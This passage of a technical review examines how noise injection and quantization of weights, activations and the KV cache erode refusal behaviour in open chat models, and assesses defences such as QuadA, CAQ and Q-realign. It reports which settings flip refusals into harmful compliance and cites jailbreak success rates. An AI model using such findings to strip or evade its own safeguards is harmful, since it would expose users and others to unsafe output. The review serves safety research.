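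Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer. They used the harmful instructions from Arditi and colleagues' study and had Llama Guard 2 judge the answers. Harmful answers increased by up to 27 per cent, a smaller effect than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Like Zhang and colleagues, Shahani and Scheutz chose noise levels that had a clear effect but left the text coherent. They also checked the answers by hand.

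Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, going straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness had made its refusals more robust. But the larger Qwen2.5-32B did give harmful answers when Zhang and colleagues added noise, while its perplexity stayed low, so the explanation may not hold for the whole family.

Neither noise test reproduces quantization. Shahani and Scheutz drew new noise for each forward pass and applied the same amount to every channel, whereas quantization can round the same low-magnitude channels to zero on every pass.

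### Early layers and the separation of prompts

Zhang and colleagues added noise to only some of each model's layers and report that noise in the first few layers did nearly all the damage to refusal. These sensitive layers were the first four in the Llama and Phi models, the first five in the Qwen models, Mixtral and Zephyr, and the first seven in Mistral-7B.

The paper describes this test in two incompatible ways. According to the formula, the noise affects the first k layers and the rest stay clean, but according to the text, it starts at layer k and continues to the end. The test shows that noise in the early layers is enough to break refusal if the formula is right, or that noise in all the later layers isn't enough if the text is right. Either finding supports the importance of early layers.

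A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that an error in an early layer passes through every later layer and can grow on the way. The test also used noise of the same size throughout the model, which disturbs layers with small activations more. A real quantizer's errors scale with the range of the activations, so a scan with one might find different sensitive layers. The test covers only the feed-forward block, so it doesn't show which layers of the KV cache are sensitive.

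The group then compared the activations for harmful and harmless prompts with and without noise. They took the first-layer activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-3-Mini at the last token of each prompt, using AdvBench for the harmful prompts and Alpaca for the harmless ones, and projected them onto two dimensions in a way that roughly preserves the distances between them. The harmful prompts formed a separate cluster without noise but overlapped with the harmless ones when noise was added. The average cosine similarity between harmful prompts (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

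Zhang and colleagues interpret this as harmful activations moving into the harmless region and so escaping the model's safety checks. The fall in similarity doesn't establish that, because independent random noise lowers the similarity between any two vectors:

new similarity ≈ old similarity / (1 + noise power / signal power)

A fall from 0.52 to 0.40 requires noise with about 30 per cent of the power of the original activations, which could point in any direction. A stronger test would measure whether the activations moved towards the harmless group or lost their component along the refusal direction. AdvBench and Alpaca also differ in wording and subject, so the first-layer clusters may partly reflect style.

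### Training models to refuse under noise

The proposed defence, QuadA, adds noise to the model during safety training so that it learns to refuse in spite of it. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. QuadA minimizes

L = −E[log σ(β log(π_ε(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_ε(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))] − λ E[cos(f₁(x_i), f₁(x_j))]

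Here x is a request, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_ε is the probability that the model, with noise in its sensitive layers, assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison with the reference model counts. The last term rewards the model for giving different prompts similar activations in the first layer, to keep the harmful prompts clustered.

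The paper's formula also adds noise to the reference model, but the version on Zhang and colleagues' project page uses the original model without noise. The project page's version better fits their stated aim of making the noisy model behave as the original does without noise.

Under the worst-case noise, attack success after QuadA ranged from 0 to 1.05 per cent across all ten models. After ordinary preference training on the same data, it ranged from 35.58 to 81.20 per cent, so the improvement comes from QuadA's changes to the training and not from the extra safety data.

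QuadA also helped against jailbreak prompts. An attack that hides the request in a word puzzle succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 75.3 per cent of the time before extra training, 58.4 per cent after ordinary preference training and 0.2 per cent after QuadA. For Phi-3.5-Mini, the rates were 96.7, 88.2 and 10.4 per cent.

The training may be sensitive to the exact noise level. Training Llama-3.1-8B with noise only 10 per cent above the worst-case level resulted in an attack success rate of 45.79 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent at the worst-case level. The paper doesn't explain why the difference was so large. If the result is right, a developer would have to find the worst-case level quite precisely for each model.

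Zhang and colleagues say QuadA adds two or three lines of code to the developer's existing safety training. They trained for one pass over 73,900 examples but don't report how long it took. QuadA also requires a search for each model's worst noise level and sensitive layers. It adds noise only to the sensitive layers because adding noise to every layer raised perplexity substantially without making the models any safer.

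The group measured utility after training only by perplexity, so it is unknown how much less useful the model became for ordinary users, if at all. A model that also refuses harmless requests could still have low perplexity and a perfect safety score. The group tested QuadA with artificial noise and jailbreaks but not with SmoothQuant or OmniQuant, so it may not restore the refusals that those quantizers removed.

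## Four-bit weights and four-bit activations together

A W4A4 model takes up as much memory as a W4A16 model, so comparing the two with identical weights would isolate the effect of 4-bit activations on refusal. Neither of the two main safety studies of W4A4 provides a clean comparison. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025; PTQ is post-training quantization) compared several W4A4 methods but left weight-only quantization to future work. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats, but its W4A4 model was too damaged for its refusals to be very informative.

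### Sixteen levels for every input

An engineer knows in advance what range the sixteen levels must cover for 4-bit weights, but for 4-bit activations the levels must also cover any outlier that an input produces.

Xiao and colleagues reported that the largest activations are about 100 times the size of ordinary ones. If the largest activation is 100 and all activations share one scale, the quantization step is 0.79 at 8 bits and 14.3 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, every value below 7.1 rounds to zero, including the ordinary values of about 1.

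In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B could still follow English instructions after W4A16 quantization with GPTQ. When Wee and colleagues used GPTQ for W4A4, the same model's perplexity rose from 7.23 to 60.8, and LLaMA2-7B's rose from 6.94 to 3,251. GPTQ compensates only for errors in the weights, so an outlier can still cause small activations to be rounded to zero.

### Spreading an outlier by rotation

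Most recent W4A4 methods rotate the activations before rounding them. A rotation matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so a layer can multiply its input by R and its weights by Rᵀ without changing the result:

XW = (XR)(RᵀW)

Take an input of (10, 0.6) and weights of (0.5, 2), which give an output of 10 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (x₁, x₂) into

((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2)

The input becomes (7.50, −6.65) and the weights become (1.77, 1.06). The output is still 6.2, but the two activations are now about the same size. The table shows what happens when a symmetric 4-bit quantizer rounds only the activations.

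| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations before rounding | (10, 0.6) | (7.50, −6.65) |
| Quantization step | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| Activations after rounding | (10, 0) | (7.50, −6.42) |
| Same values, rotated back | (10, 0) | (9.84, 0.76) |
| Output (exact value 6.2) | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The benefit grows with the number of channels. A Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√n or −1/√n, spreads a single outlier of size M over n channels by adding or subtracting M/√n in each. With 4,096 channels, an outlier of 100 adds or subtracts about 1.6 in each. If the other activations are about 1 and roughly follow a bell curve, the largest rotated value is about 5. The 4-bit step then falls from 14.3 to about 0.7.

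QuaRot uses randomized Hadamard rotations, while SpinQuant learns its rotation matrices from calibration data. OSTQuant learns rotations together with per-channel scaling factors similar to SmoothQuant's. It rotates the whole residual stream, starting from the embedding layer, and merges the matrices into the model's weights before use.

Rotation doesn't weaken the refusal direction, because it preserves dot products. If x is an activation, r̂ is the refusal direction and R is the rotation matrix, then (xR)·(r̂R) = x·r̂. Any loss of refusal must come from the rounding that follows. Rotation also makes the rounding error more like random noise by spreading it over all the original channels. Without rotation, rounding sets the same small channels to zero for every token. Rotation should therefore help refusal by more than the smaller quantization step alone would suggest, but this needs to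 be tested by counting refusals.

### A loss built from two reference models

Wee and colleagues argue that the usual W4A4 methods have the wrong objective, because they choose rotations to keep the quantized model's outputs close to the original's and treat an error in a safety-related word like any other error. Their own method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), compares the quantized model with both the instruction-tuned model and its pre-trained base model. An earlier version of the paper called the method Alignment-Aware Quantization.

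For each position in a text, all three models assign a probability to every possible next token. CAQ selects two sets of 500 tokens. S_top contains the tokens that the instruction-tuned model considers most likely, and S_diff contains those whose probabilities differ most between the instruction-tuned and pre-trained models. The method rescales the probabilities within each set so that they sum to one, then minimizes

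L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) on S_top − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q) on S_diff

Here p_FT, p_PT and p_Q are the probabilities from the instruction-tuned, pre-trained and quantized models. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the instruction-tuned one, and the second pushes it away from the pre-trained one. The group set α to 0.75.

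CAQ freezes the original weights and optimizes only OSTQuant's rotation and scaling parameters. Since these cancel out at full precision, they can affect the output only by changing rounding errors. The calibration data are 128 samples from WikiText-2, with no harmful requests. After optimization, GPTQ produces the final 4-bit weights. The optimization took about 26 minutes for LLaMA2-7B on one A100 GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

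The loss can also make the quantized model overshoot the instruction-tuned one. Suppose the instruction-tuned model gives a refusal word a probability of 90 per cent and the pre-trained model gives it 20 per cent, with one other word taking the rest. If the quantized model matches the 90 per cent, the loss is −1.02. At 99 per cent it is −2.24, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches 100 per cent. The same happens with α = 1, although the paper's appendix argues that the full-vocabulary loss is then lowest when the quantized model exactly matches the instruction-tuned one.

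This may be why two simpler versions of the loss failed at α = 1, with perplexities of 69,031 and 210,176. CAQ's choice of tokens kept perplexity at 8.43 with the same α. The group didn't report whether CAQ makes models refuse more harmless requests, an expected side effect of this kind of overshoot.

### Safety scores with W4A4

The main safety measure was accuracy on SafetyBench, the set of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the scores as percentages. GPTQ and every method listed after it used W4A4.

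| | LLaMA3.1-8B | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 16 bits | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Instruction-tuned, 16 bits | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| QuaRot | 54.8 | 47.1 | 65.2 |
| SpinQuant | 54.9 | 48.2 | 65.6 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| CAQ | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

On Mistral-7B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, CAQ scored 57.8 per cent, OSTQuant 57.1 and SpinQuant 54.6. The 16-bit instruction-tuned model scored between 59 and 60.

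GPTQ's scores are close to what guessing would produce. All three models in the table end up near 36 per cent, whatever their original score. LLaMA3.1-8B quantized with GPTQ scored about 50 per cent in the two categories on offensiveness and unfairness, as guessing would on questions with two options. It scored about 25 per cent in the categories on mental health, illegal activities and privacy, as guessing would on questions with four. The model had lost the ability to answer questions, including those about safety.

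The rotation methods did much better, and most of the remaining loss also seems to be a loss of general ability rather than of safety alone. OSTQuant cut LLaMA3.1-8B's SafetyBench score by 5.1 points and, in the same setup, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 5.5 points, from 68.25 to 62.78 per cent. On LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on eleven ordinary tasks fell by 2.2 points and the SafetyBench score by only 1.1. Safety and general ability fell by similar amounts in these results, although Wee and colleagues conclude that the two diverge under quantization.

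The result on LLaMA3.1-8B is better evidence for their view, since CAQ raised the SafetyBench score by 2.6 points over OSTQuant while leaving MMLU unchanged. But the gain depends on α. Scores ranged from 58.1 to 60.1 per cent for α between 0.1 and 1, without a steady trend, and the chosen value of 0.75 gave the highest. On the other three models, CAQ gained between 0.3 and 0.8 points over OSTQuant. The sampling error of a single score is about half a point if the test used all of SafetyBench's roughly 11,400 questions, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

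SafetyBench also doesn't measure refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B without changing its SafetyBench score. Another reason to doubt the benchmark is that a model that can barely predict ordinary text can apparently still pick safe answers from a list. One failed version of the CAQ loss had a perplexity of 69,031 but still scored 55.7 per cent, slightly above QuaRot, whose perplexity was 8.81.

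The group also measured attack success on AdvBench, but only for Qwen2-7B. According to their plot, CAQ had the best combination of SafetyBench score and attack success of the methods compared. This is the paper's most relevant result for refusal, but it has no weight-only result to compare with. W4A16 scores from another study can't be used instead. Al Hakim and colleagues reported a SafetyBench score of 76.5 per cent for the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B, nearly 14 points higher than in this study, so the two groups must have run the benchmark differently.

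### Using the quantizer to restore refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often weakens its refusals, even when the training data are harmless. Tan and colleagues use the subsequent quantization step to restore them. Their method, Q-realign, needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, when it still refused reliably.

The method first runs harmful and harmless prompts through the older model and averages each layer's activations over the tokens. It then trains a linear classifier for each layer, which computes w·h + b from the averaged activation h and labels the prompt harmful if the result is positive. These classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate in every layer.

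It then quantizes the fine-tuned model. Like OmniQuant, on which it builds, it learns how to scale the activation channels and where to clip the weights. It uses a different loss for each kind of prompt:

Harmless prompts: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

Harmful prompts: λ log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized weights and activations, and λ controls the strength of the second loss. The first loss keeps the layer's output on harmless prompts close to the original. The second loss is large when a harmful prompt's activation lies on the harmless side of the boundary. Without the factor λ, it is 2.13 at w·ĥ + b = −2 and 0.13 at w·ĥ + b = 2. The group used 150 harmful and 50 harmless samples for calibration.

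In the main tests, the group fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on Alpaca instructions mixed with harmful examples, then measured the share of AdvBench answers that a classifier labelled harmful. They quantized to W8A8. With 10 per cent harmful examples in the training data, Q-realign lowered this share from 44.2 to 8.7 per cent, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 48.3 to 47.8 per cent. With 20 per cent harmful examples, the share fell from 51.0 to 11.0 per cent. Harmful answers also fell from 67.1 to 4.0 per cent on Gemma2-9B and from 60.4 to 5.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. Restoring a 7B model's safety took about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090.

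These changes are far larger than those Al Hakim and colleagues measured with ordinary W8A8. They come from a quantizer whose scales and clipping limits were trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so they don't show that rounding itself makes models safer. But two models with the same W8A8 label can differ greatly in how often they refuse, depending on how an engineer chose the scales and clipping limits. The group that trained the quantizer judged usefulness by accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks or MMLU, which wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

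The bit-width comparison includes W4A16 and W4A4. All rows use LLaMA2-7B-Chat with 10 per cent harmful examples, and all the quantized models use the safety loss.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, without Q-realign | 44.23 | 48.30 |
| Q-realign, W8A8 | 8.65 | 47.77 |
| Q-realign, W4A16 | 13.63 | 45.36 |
| Q-realign, W4A4 | 2.88 | 28.36 |

The W4A4 model scored 28.36 per cent on MMLU, which is not much better than guessing because the questions have four options. Its rate of harmful answers was nearly 11 points lower at the same weight memory, but Tan and colleagues report that its answers had become less coherent and call the low harmful score meaningless. Q-realign doesn't use rotations, and they suggest combining it with a method such as SpinQuant. A fair test would also need a pair of models without the safety loss, since that loss may work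 better at some precisions than at others.

The order of fine-tuning and quantization may also matter. In Q-realign, fine-tuning comes before quantization. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* studies models fine-tuned with quantization already in place, and reports that they lose their safety training much more easily than full-precision models. It attributes this to quantization errors, which first shift the model's safety behaviour and then distort the path fine-tuning takes.

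### NVFP4 and separated outliers

Newer hardware formats limit the damage from outliers by using very small groups. NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format on recent NVIDIA GPUs, gives every 16 neighbouring values their own scale. According to Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OCGQuant*, each value is a sign and one of eight magnitudes:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

Each block of 16 values has an FP8 scale, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per value. Another scale covers the whole tensor.

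If a block contains 60 alongside 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, its scale is 10 and its smallest nonzero level is 5. All three small values round to zero, as they do with ordinary 4-bit integers. But the 60 affects only the 15 other values in its block, whereas with a single scale for the token it could affect thousands. In a separate block with a maximum of 0.4, the small values would round to 0.4, −0.27 and 0.2.

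NVFP4 makes plain rounding usable. Yao and colleagues found that rounding weights and activations to NVFP4 without further correction raised the pre-trained Llama3.1-8B's perplexity from 6.24 to 6.95. In Wee and colleagues' tests, plain W4A4 rounding raised the instruction-tuned version's perplexity from 7.23 to 118.

Rotation is less useful with such small blocks, probably because it spreads outliers into blocks that had none. Compared with plain NVFP4 rounding, QuaRot raised perplexity from 8.62 to 8.92 on Llama3.2-3B and from 10.07 to 10.25 on Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 19.25 to 18.12 on Qwen3-1.7B.

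OCGQuant reorders the channels instead. It ranks them by their typical size on calibration texts, then places each large outlier channel in a block with the 15 smallest channels that remain. The outlier still sets a coarse scale, but the other channels in the block are so close to zero that rounding them adds little absolute error. This lowered perplexity to 6.75 on Llama3.1-8B and to 16.71 on Qwen3-1.7B, the latter almost the same as the 16-bit figure of 16.67.

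*OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps outliers out of the 4-bit calculation. It picks one channel from each group of neighbouring channels and sends it through a small 16-bit multiplication. LLM.int8() does much the same at 8 bits, but OSC fixes the list of channels in advance. This works only if the outliers stay in the same channels. To test that, the researchers took the tokens for which a group contained an outlier and counted how often the largest value was in the channel that held it most often.

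In Qwen3-8B, this share was 60 to 80 per cent for the inputs to attention and 60 to 70 per cent for the inputs to the gate and up projections, but only 20 to 35 per cent for the inputs to the down projections. Yang and colleagues had found that the down-projection inputs of other models spike in only a few tokens, and a fixed list of channels can't capture those spikes. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore use FP8 for the down projections. The full method lowered average accuracy by 2.19 points on Qwen3-8B and 1.12 points on Qwen3-30B, and ran up to 1.78 times as fast as W8A8 multiplication. It is not a pure W4A4 format, and if the down projections' weights also take 8 bits, it saves less memory than W4A16.

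Neither set of results includes refusal rates. Yao and colleagues tested perplexity and accuracy on ordinary tasks, and the main results for OSC are accuracy and speed. Good accuracy makes these formats better candidates for a matched safety test than the W4A4 model in Q-realign, because their answers should stay readable, but it doesn't guarantee that the models will still refuse harmful requests. OCGQuant places the smallest channels where they are most likely to become zero, which raises perplexity only slightly. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, setting the smallest quarter of the activations to zero with TEAL also raised perplexity only slightly, yet it removed many of the model's refusals.

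## KV-cache quantization across eleven models

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models, from Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) to Qwen-2.5-72B. They quantized the KV cache to widths from 8 bits down to 2 and kept everything else at 16 bits. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 90.3 per cent of the AdvBench requests it had refused at 16 bits, while Mistral-Small-24B still refused every one.

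### How the study rounded the cache

The study simulated a low-bit cache by rounding the outputs of each layer's key and value projections, then converting them back to 16 bits before attention. Each token had its own scale and zero point in each layer. As a check, the researchers stored Qwen-2.5-7B's keys and values as real integers on an AMD GPU and sent the model 19 harmful requests that it had refused at 16 bits. With an 8-bit cache, it complied with one of them, and with a 4-bit cache, it complied with all 19.

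The 1,894 prompts came from five sets. Besides AdvBench and the safe XSTest prompts, the group used 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, and 541 IFEval prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check. The group wrote the other 63 prompts, which were direct harmful requests, requests for private information and jailbreaks. The models had no system prompt and always produced the most likely next token. When the group repeated four of the tests with random sampling, the average flip rates changed by less than five points.

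The study didn't test weight-only quantization, so it doesn't show how 4-bit weights would affect the same models. The nearest figures are from Kaya's tests of 4-bit weights on direct requests, where the flip rate was 0.2 to 3.1 per cent in three smaller models. The study's models are also fairly old, released from 2023 to early 2025.

### Flip rates from 8 bits to 2

The table shows the conditional flip rate on AdvBench in per cent. The number in brackets is the model's perplexity divided by its perplexity at 16 bits.

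| Model | Refused at 16 bits (%) | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0 | 0.2 | 90.3 (6,900) | 80.6 (10,700) | 80.2 (8,110) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 2.7 | 15.2 (1.03) | 17.1 (1.35) | 80.2 (27) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7 | 3.2 | 10.6 (1.10) | 11.4 (2.6) | 93.1 (107) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 (1.03) | 20.1 (1.26) | 83.1 (42) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 | 0.6 | 4.8 (1.19) | 43.7 (4.9) | 98.0 (146) |
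| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 (1.09) | 51.6 (9.1) | 85.5 (13,800) |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 (1.03) | 2.4 (2.4) | 87.2 (3,940) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 (1.12) | 1.7 (4.8) | 58.1 (254) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (1.02) | 0.8 (1.5) | 91.8 (335) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 (1.10) | 1.2 (3.6) | 98.4 (2,680) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 (1.02) | 1.2 (1.2) | 50.0 (9.9) |

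An 8-bit cache had little effect on any of the models, and a 2-bit cache ruined them all. Between those widths, the models differed greatly. At 4 bits, the flip rate was below 5 per cent in seven of the eleven. The rate could rise abruptly, as in Gemma, where it went from 0.8 per cent at 3 bits to 91.8 per cent at 2 bits.

Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because the paper reports different rates for the same condition in different places. Mixtral's reported rate at 4 bits ranges from 10.2 to 12.5 per cent, and Mistral-Small's at 2 bits ranges from 41.6 to 50.0 per cent.

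The choice of requests matters more. On HarmBench, the 4-bit flip rate was 5.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.8 for Phi-3.5-mini and 20.2 for Mistral-7B. Before quantization, the models had refused far fewer of these requests (35.6 per cent for Mistral-7B), so more of their refusals may have been borderline.

### Lost refusals and broken text

Xu and colleagues argue that cache quantization can remove refusals while perplexity barely changes. In their main example, Mistral-7B at 4 bits, the flip rate was 15.2 per cent and perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. The other high flip rates they emphasize came with clear damage to the text. Perplexity rose ninefold in DeepSeek at 3 bits, and more than 250-fold in Llama and Gemma at 2 bits.

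Quantization mostly changed which requests Mistral and Mixtral refused, rather than how many. At 3 bits, Mistral had a flip rate of 17.1 per cent, but it refused 63.5 per cent of the requests, slightly more than at 16 bits. It is a weak example of lost safety because it gained about as many refusals as it lost. Mixtral's refusal rate was the same at 4 bits as at 16.

Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of an apparently selective loss of refusal. Its refusal rate fell from 91.9 to 74.6 per cent, while its perplexity rose by only 26 per cent, which suggests it could still write. On XSTest, its refusal rate for safe prompts stayed at 2.0 per cent after quantization, but it complied with 23.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. But the paper reports IFEval scores only for Qwen-2.5-7B, so Yi may have lost other abilities too.

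By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B refused more AdvBench requests at 3 bits (96.3 per cent, up from 93.1), even though its perplexity rose almost fivefold. It also refused 30.4 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 7.6.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal failed along with everything else, somewhat later than instruction following. The last column of this table covers the 18 direct harmful requests from the group's own prompts that Qwen refused at 16 bits.

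| Cache | Perplexity | IFEval prompts passed (%) | Direct requests flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.52 | 69.5 | – |
| 8 bits | 6.90 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 6 bits | 1,803 | 16.8 | 27.8 |
| 4 bits | 44,985 | 16.6 | 83.3 |

At 6 bits, perplexity rose about 277-fold, to 1,803. The paper's text incorrectly gives the rise as 1,803-fold. Even at 8 bits, Qwen failed 23 per cent of the IFEval prompts it had passed at 16 bits, although its flip rate on AdvBench was only 0.2 per cent. An operator who tested Qwen on ordinary instructions would have noticed the damage before the refusals disappeared.

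At 2 bits, over-refusal and unsafe compliance both rose in all eleven models. WildGuard labelled between 48 and 99 per cent of the answers to safe XSTest prompts as refusals. It also labelled the models as complying with 31 to 83 per cent of the unsafe prompts they had refused before quantization. For Yi-1.5-9B, false refusals rose from 2.0 to 85.2 per cent, and the model complied with 54.9 per cent of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

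Some of this may come from how WildGuard labels broken text. According to WildGuard's labels, Qwen with a 4-bit cache complied with 60.4 per cent of the unsafe prompts it had refused before quantization, while refusing nearly all the safe ones. It is not obvious why a quantized cache would lead a model to do both. WildGuard takes both the request and the answer as input, so its label for a garbled answer may depend on the request.

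The human audit can't show whether Qwen's answers were readable. It covered roughly 25 answers per condition, too few to produce the 1.0 per cent flip rate that the paper gives for Llama-3.1-8B under human labels. The reported rates probably combine human labels for the sampled answers with WildGuard's labels for all the others, so Qwen's 90.5 per cent is based largely on WildGuard's labels.

### Keys and values

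An error in a key does more damage than an error of the same size in a value, because keys enter attention before the softmax. If rounding adds an error e to a key k, the token's score for a query q becomes

q·(k + e)/√d = q·k/√d + q·e/√d

The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so an error of 2 in one token's score multiplies its weight by 7.4 relative to the other tokens. Errors in the values only enter a weighted average, Σ aᵢ(vᵢ + eᵢ), where errors from different tokens partly cancel.

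The group rounded only the keys, only the values, or both to 4 bits in nine of the models. The table gives the number of AdvBench refusals that flipped for each condition.

| Model | Refusals at 16 bits | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 515 | 475 | 3 | 465 |
| Mistral-7B | 328 | 38 | 29 | 50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 376 | 41 | 29 | 47 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 478 | 23 | 9 | 26 |
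| Phi-3.5-mini | 504 | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 488 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 484 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 515 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 510 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the keys account for 76 to 102 per cent of the damage in eight of the nine models, and 46 per cent in the ninth, Phi-3.5-mini. They divide the number of refusals that flipped when the keys were rounded by the number that flipped when both keys and values were rounded. The percentage depends on only four flips for Llama and one for Gemma. It can't be calculated for Mistral-Small, because no refusals flipped when both were rounded. That leaves five of the eight models with enough flips to support the claim.

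In Mistral-7B, quantizing only the keys produced 76 per cent as many flips as quantizing both keys and values, and quantizing only the values produced 58 per cent as many, so these percentages are not shares of the total damage. Qwen was the only model in which quantizing the values hardly mattered. An operator could keep Qwen's keys at 16 bits and round its values to 4, for a flip rate of 0.6 per cent, but this would reduce the cache's size by 37.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if both were rounded to 4 bits.

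Keys also had larger rounding errors than values, with a mean squared error 4 to 87 times as large, depending on the model. Outliers are one reason, but *VecInfer* (2025), a paper on low-bit caches, reports that keys remained more sensitive than values even after a transformation suppressed the outliers. The exponential in the softmax could explain some of the remaining difference.

At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B had 18 flips with only the keys rounded but 8 with both keys and values rounded. The group examined 16 requests that flipped only when the keys alone were rounded. Those answers were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters. With both rounded, the answers to the same requests averaged 76 characters and were much less predictable under the 16-bit model. The group concludes that rounding the values had garbled the answers and that WildGuard had counted them as refusals. A low flip rate at 3 or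 2 bits therefore doesn't prove that a model still refuses.

### Single-layer tests

The group also tested one layer at a time, rounding its keys and values to 3 bits and leaving the other layers at 16 bits. These tests used a single scale for the whole layer, which is coarser scaling than in the main experiments, and mostly used the group's own 63 prompts.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, quantizing the KV cache of layer 0, the first layer, flipped 68.8 per cent of the refusals. No other layer flipped more than 20.8 per cent. The effect was spread across more layers in Yi-1.5-9B. Its most sensitive layer, layer 31, flipped 23.5 per cent, and 33 of its 48 layers flipped more than 10 per cent each. Yi had refused only 34 of the prompts, so four flips were enough to exceed 10 per cent.

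The result for Qwen held on AdvBench, where layer 0 had a flip rate of 82.9 per cent, but the result for Yi did not, as no layer's flip rate exceeded 5.9 per cent. At 16 bits, Yi refused 91.9 per cent of AdvBench requests but only 54.0 per cent of the 63 prompts, so its wide spread of sensitive layers may apply mainly to borderline requests.

Rounding Qwen's last layer flipped 56.3 per cent of its AdvBench refusals when the whole layer shared one quantization scale, but none when each token had its own scale, as in the main experiments. Rounding layer 0 flipped 96.9 per cent with per-token scales, which was more than with a single scale.

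Rounding more layers sometimes produced fewer flips. In Mistral-7B, rounding the first four layers flipped 81.6 per cent of the refusals on the 63 prompts, while rounding all 32 flipped 60.5 per cent. Garbled answers that WildGuard counted as refusals could explain this, as could errors that partly cancel between layers.

All 465 of the Qwen answers that flipped from refusal to compliance at 4 bits differed from the 16-bit answer at the first token, while Mistral's typically diverged around the sixth. In the simulation, the model uses rounded keys and values while it reads the prompt, so this can affect even the first token. A serving program that processes the whole prompt with exact keys and values, and rounds them only for storage, would produce the same first token as at 16 bits, so Qwen might refuse more often than it did in the simulation.

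### The bias in Qwen's keys

Independent work on cache quantization suggests why Qwen is so fragile. Qwen2.5 models add a bias, a fixed vector β, when they compute a key from a token's normalized vector z:

k = W_k z + β

Some Qwen models add a bias to their keys, which Llama models don't do. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) explains that this bias can make up most of the key's length, leaving only a few quantizer levels for the part that depends on the token. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found key biases as large as 402 in a 1.5B Qwen model and extremely large ones in a 7B model. Reasoning models built on these two inherited the biases, and their accuracy collapsed when QuaRot quantized the KV cache.

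Suppose one channel of a key is 402 because of its bias and all the others lie between −2 and 2. The range is 404, so the quantization step for that token is 1.58 at 8 bits, 6.4 at 6 bits and 26.9 at 4 bits. The ordinary channels still have three levels at 8 bits, but they all round to zero at 6 bits. If the software stored the bias separately and rounded only the rest of the key, the 4-bit step would be about 0.27. A zero point for each token can't remove an offset from just one channel, because it shifts all the channels together.

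This would explain why Qwen-2.5-7B breaks down between 8 bits and 6, and why nearly all the damage comes from its keys. It also fits the KIVI result. KIVI gives each key channel its own scale, and it lowered Qwen's 4-bit flip rate from 90.3 to 13.8 per cent. Layer 0's importance is also unusual. *QJL* (2024) found no significant key outliers in the first layers of Llama-2, but about four large channels in the deeper layers.

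The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because the value of 402 comes from a smaller model than the one that lost its refusals. A direct test would be to round Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's keys before adding the bias, then count refusals.

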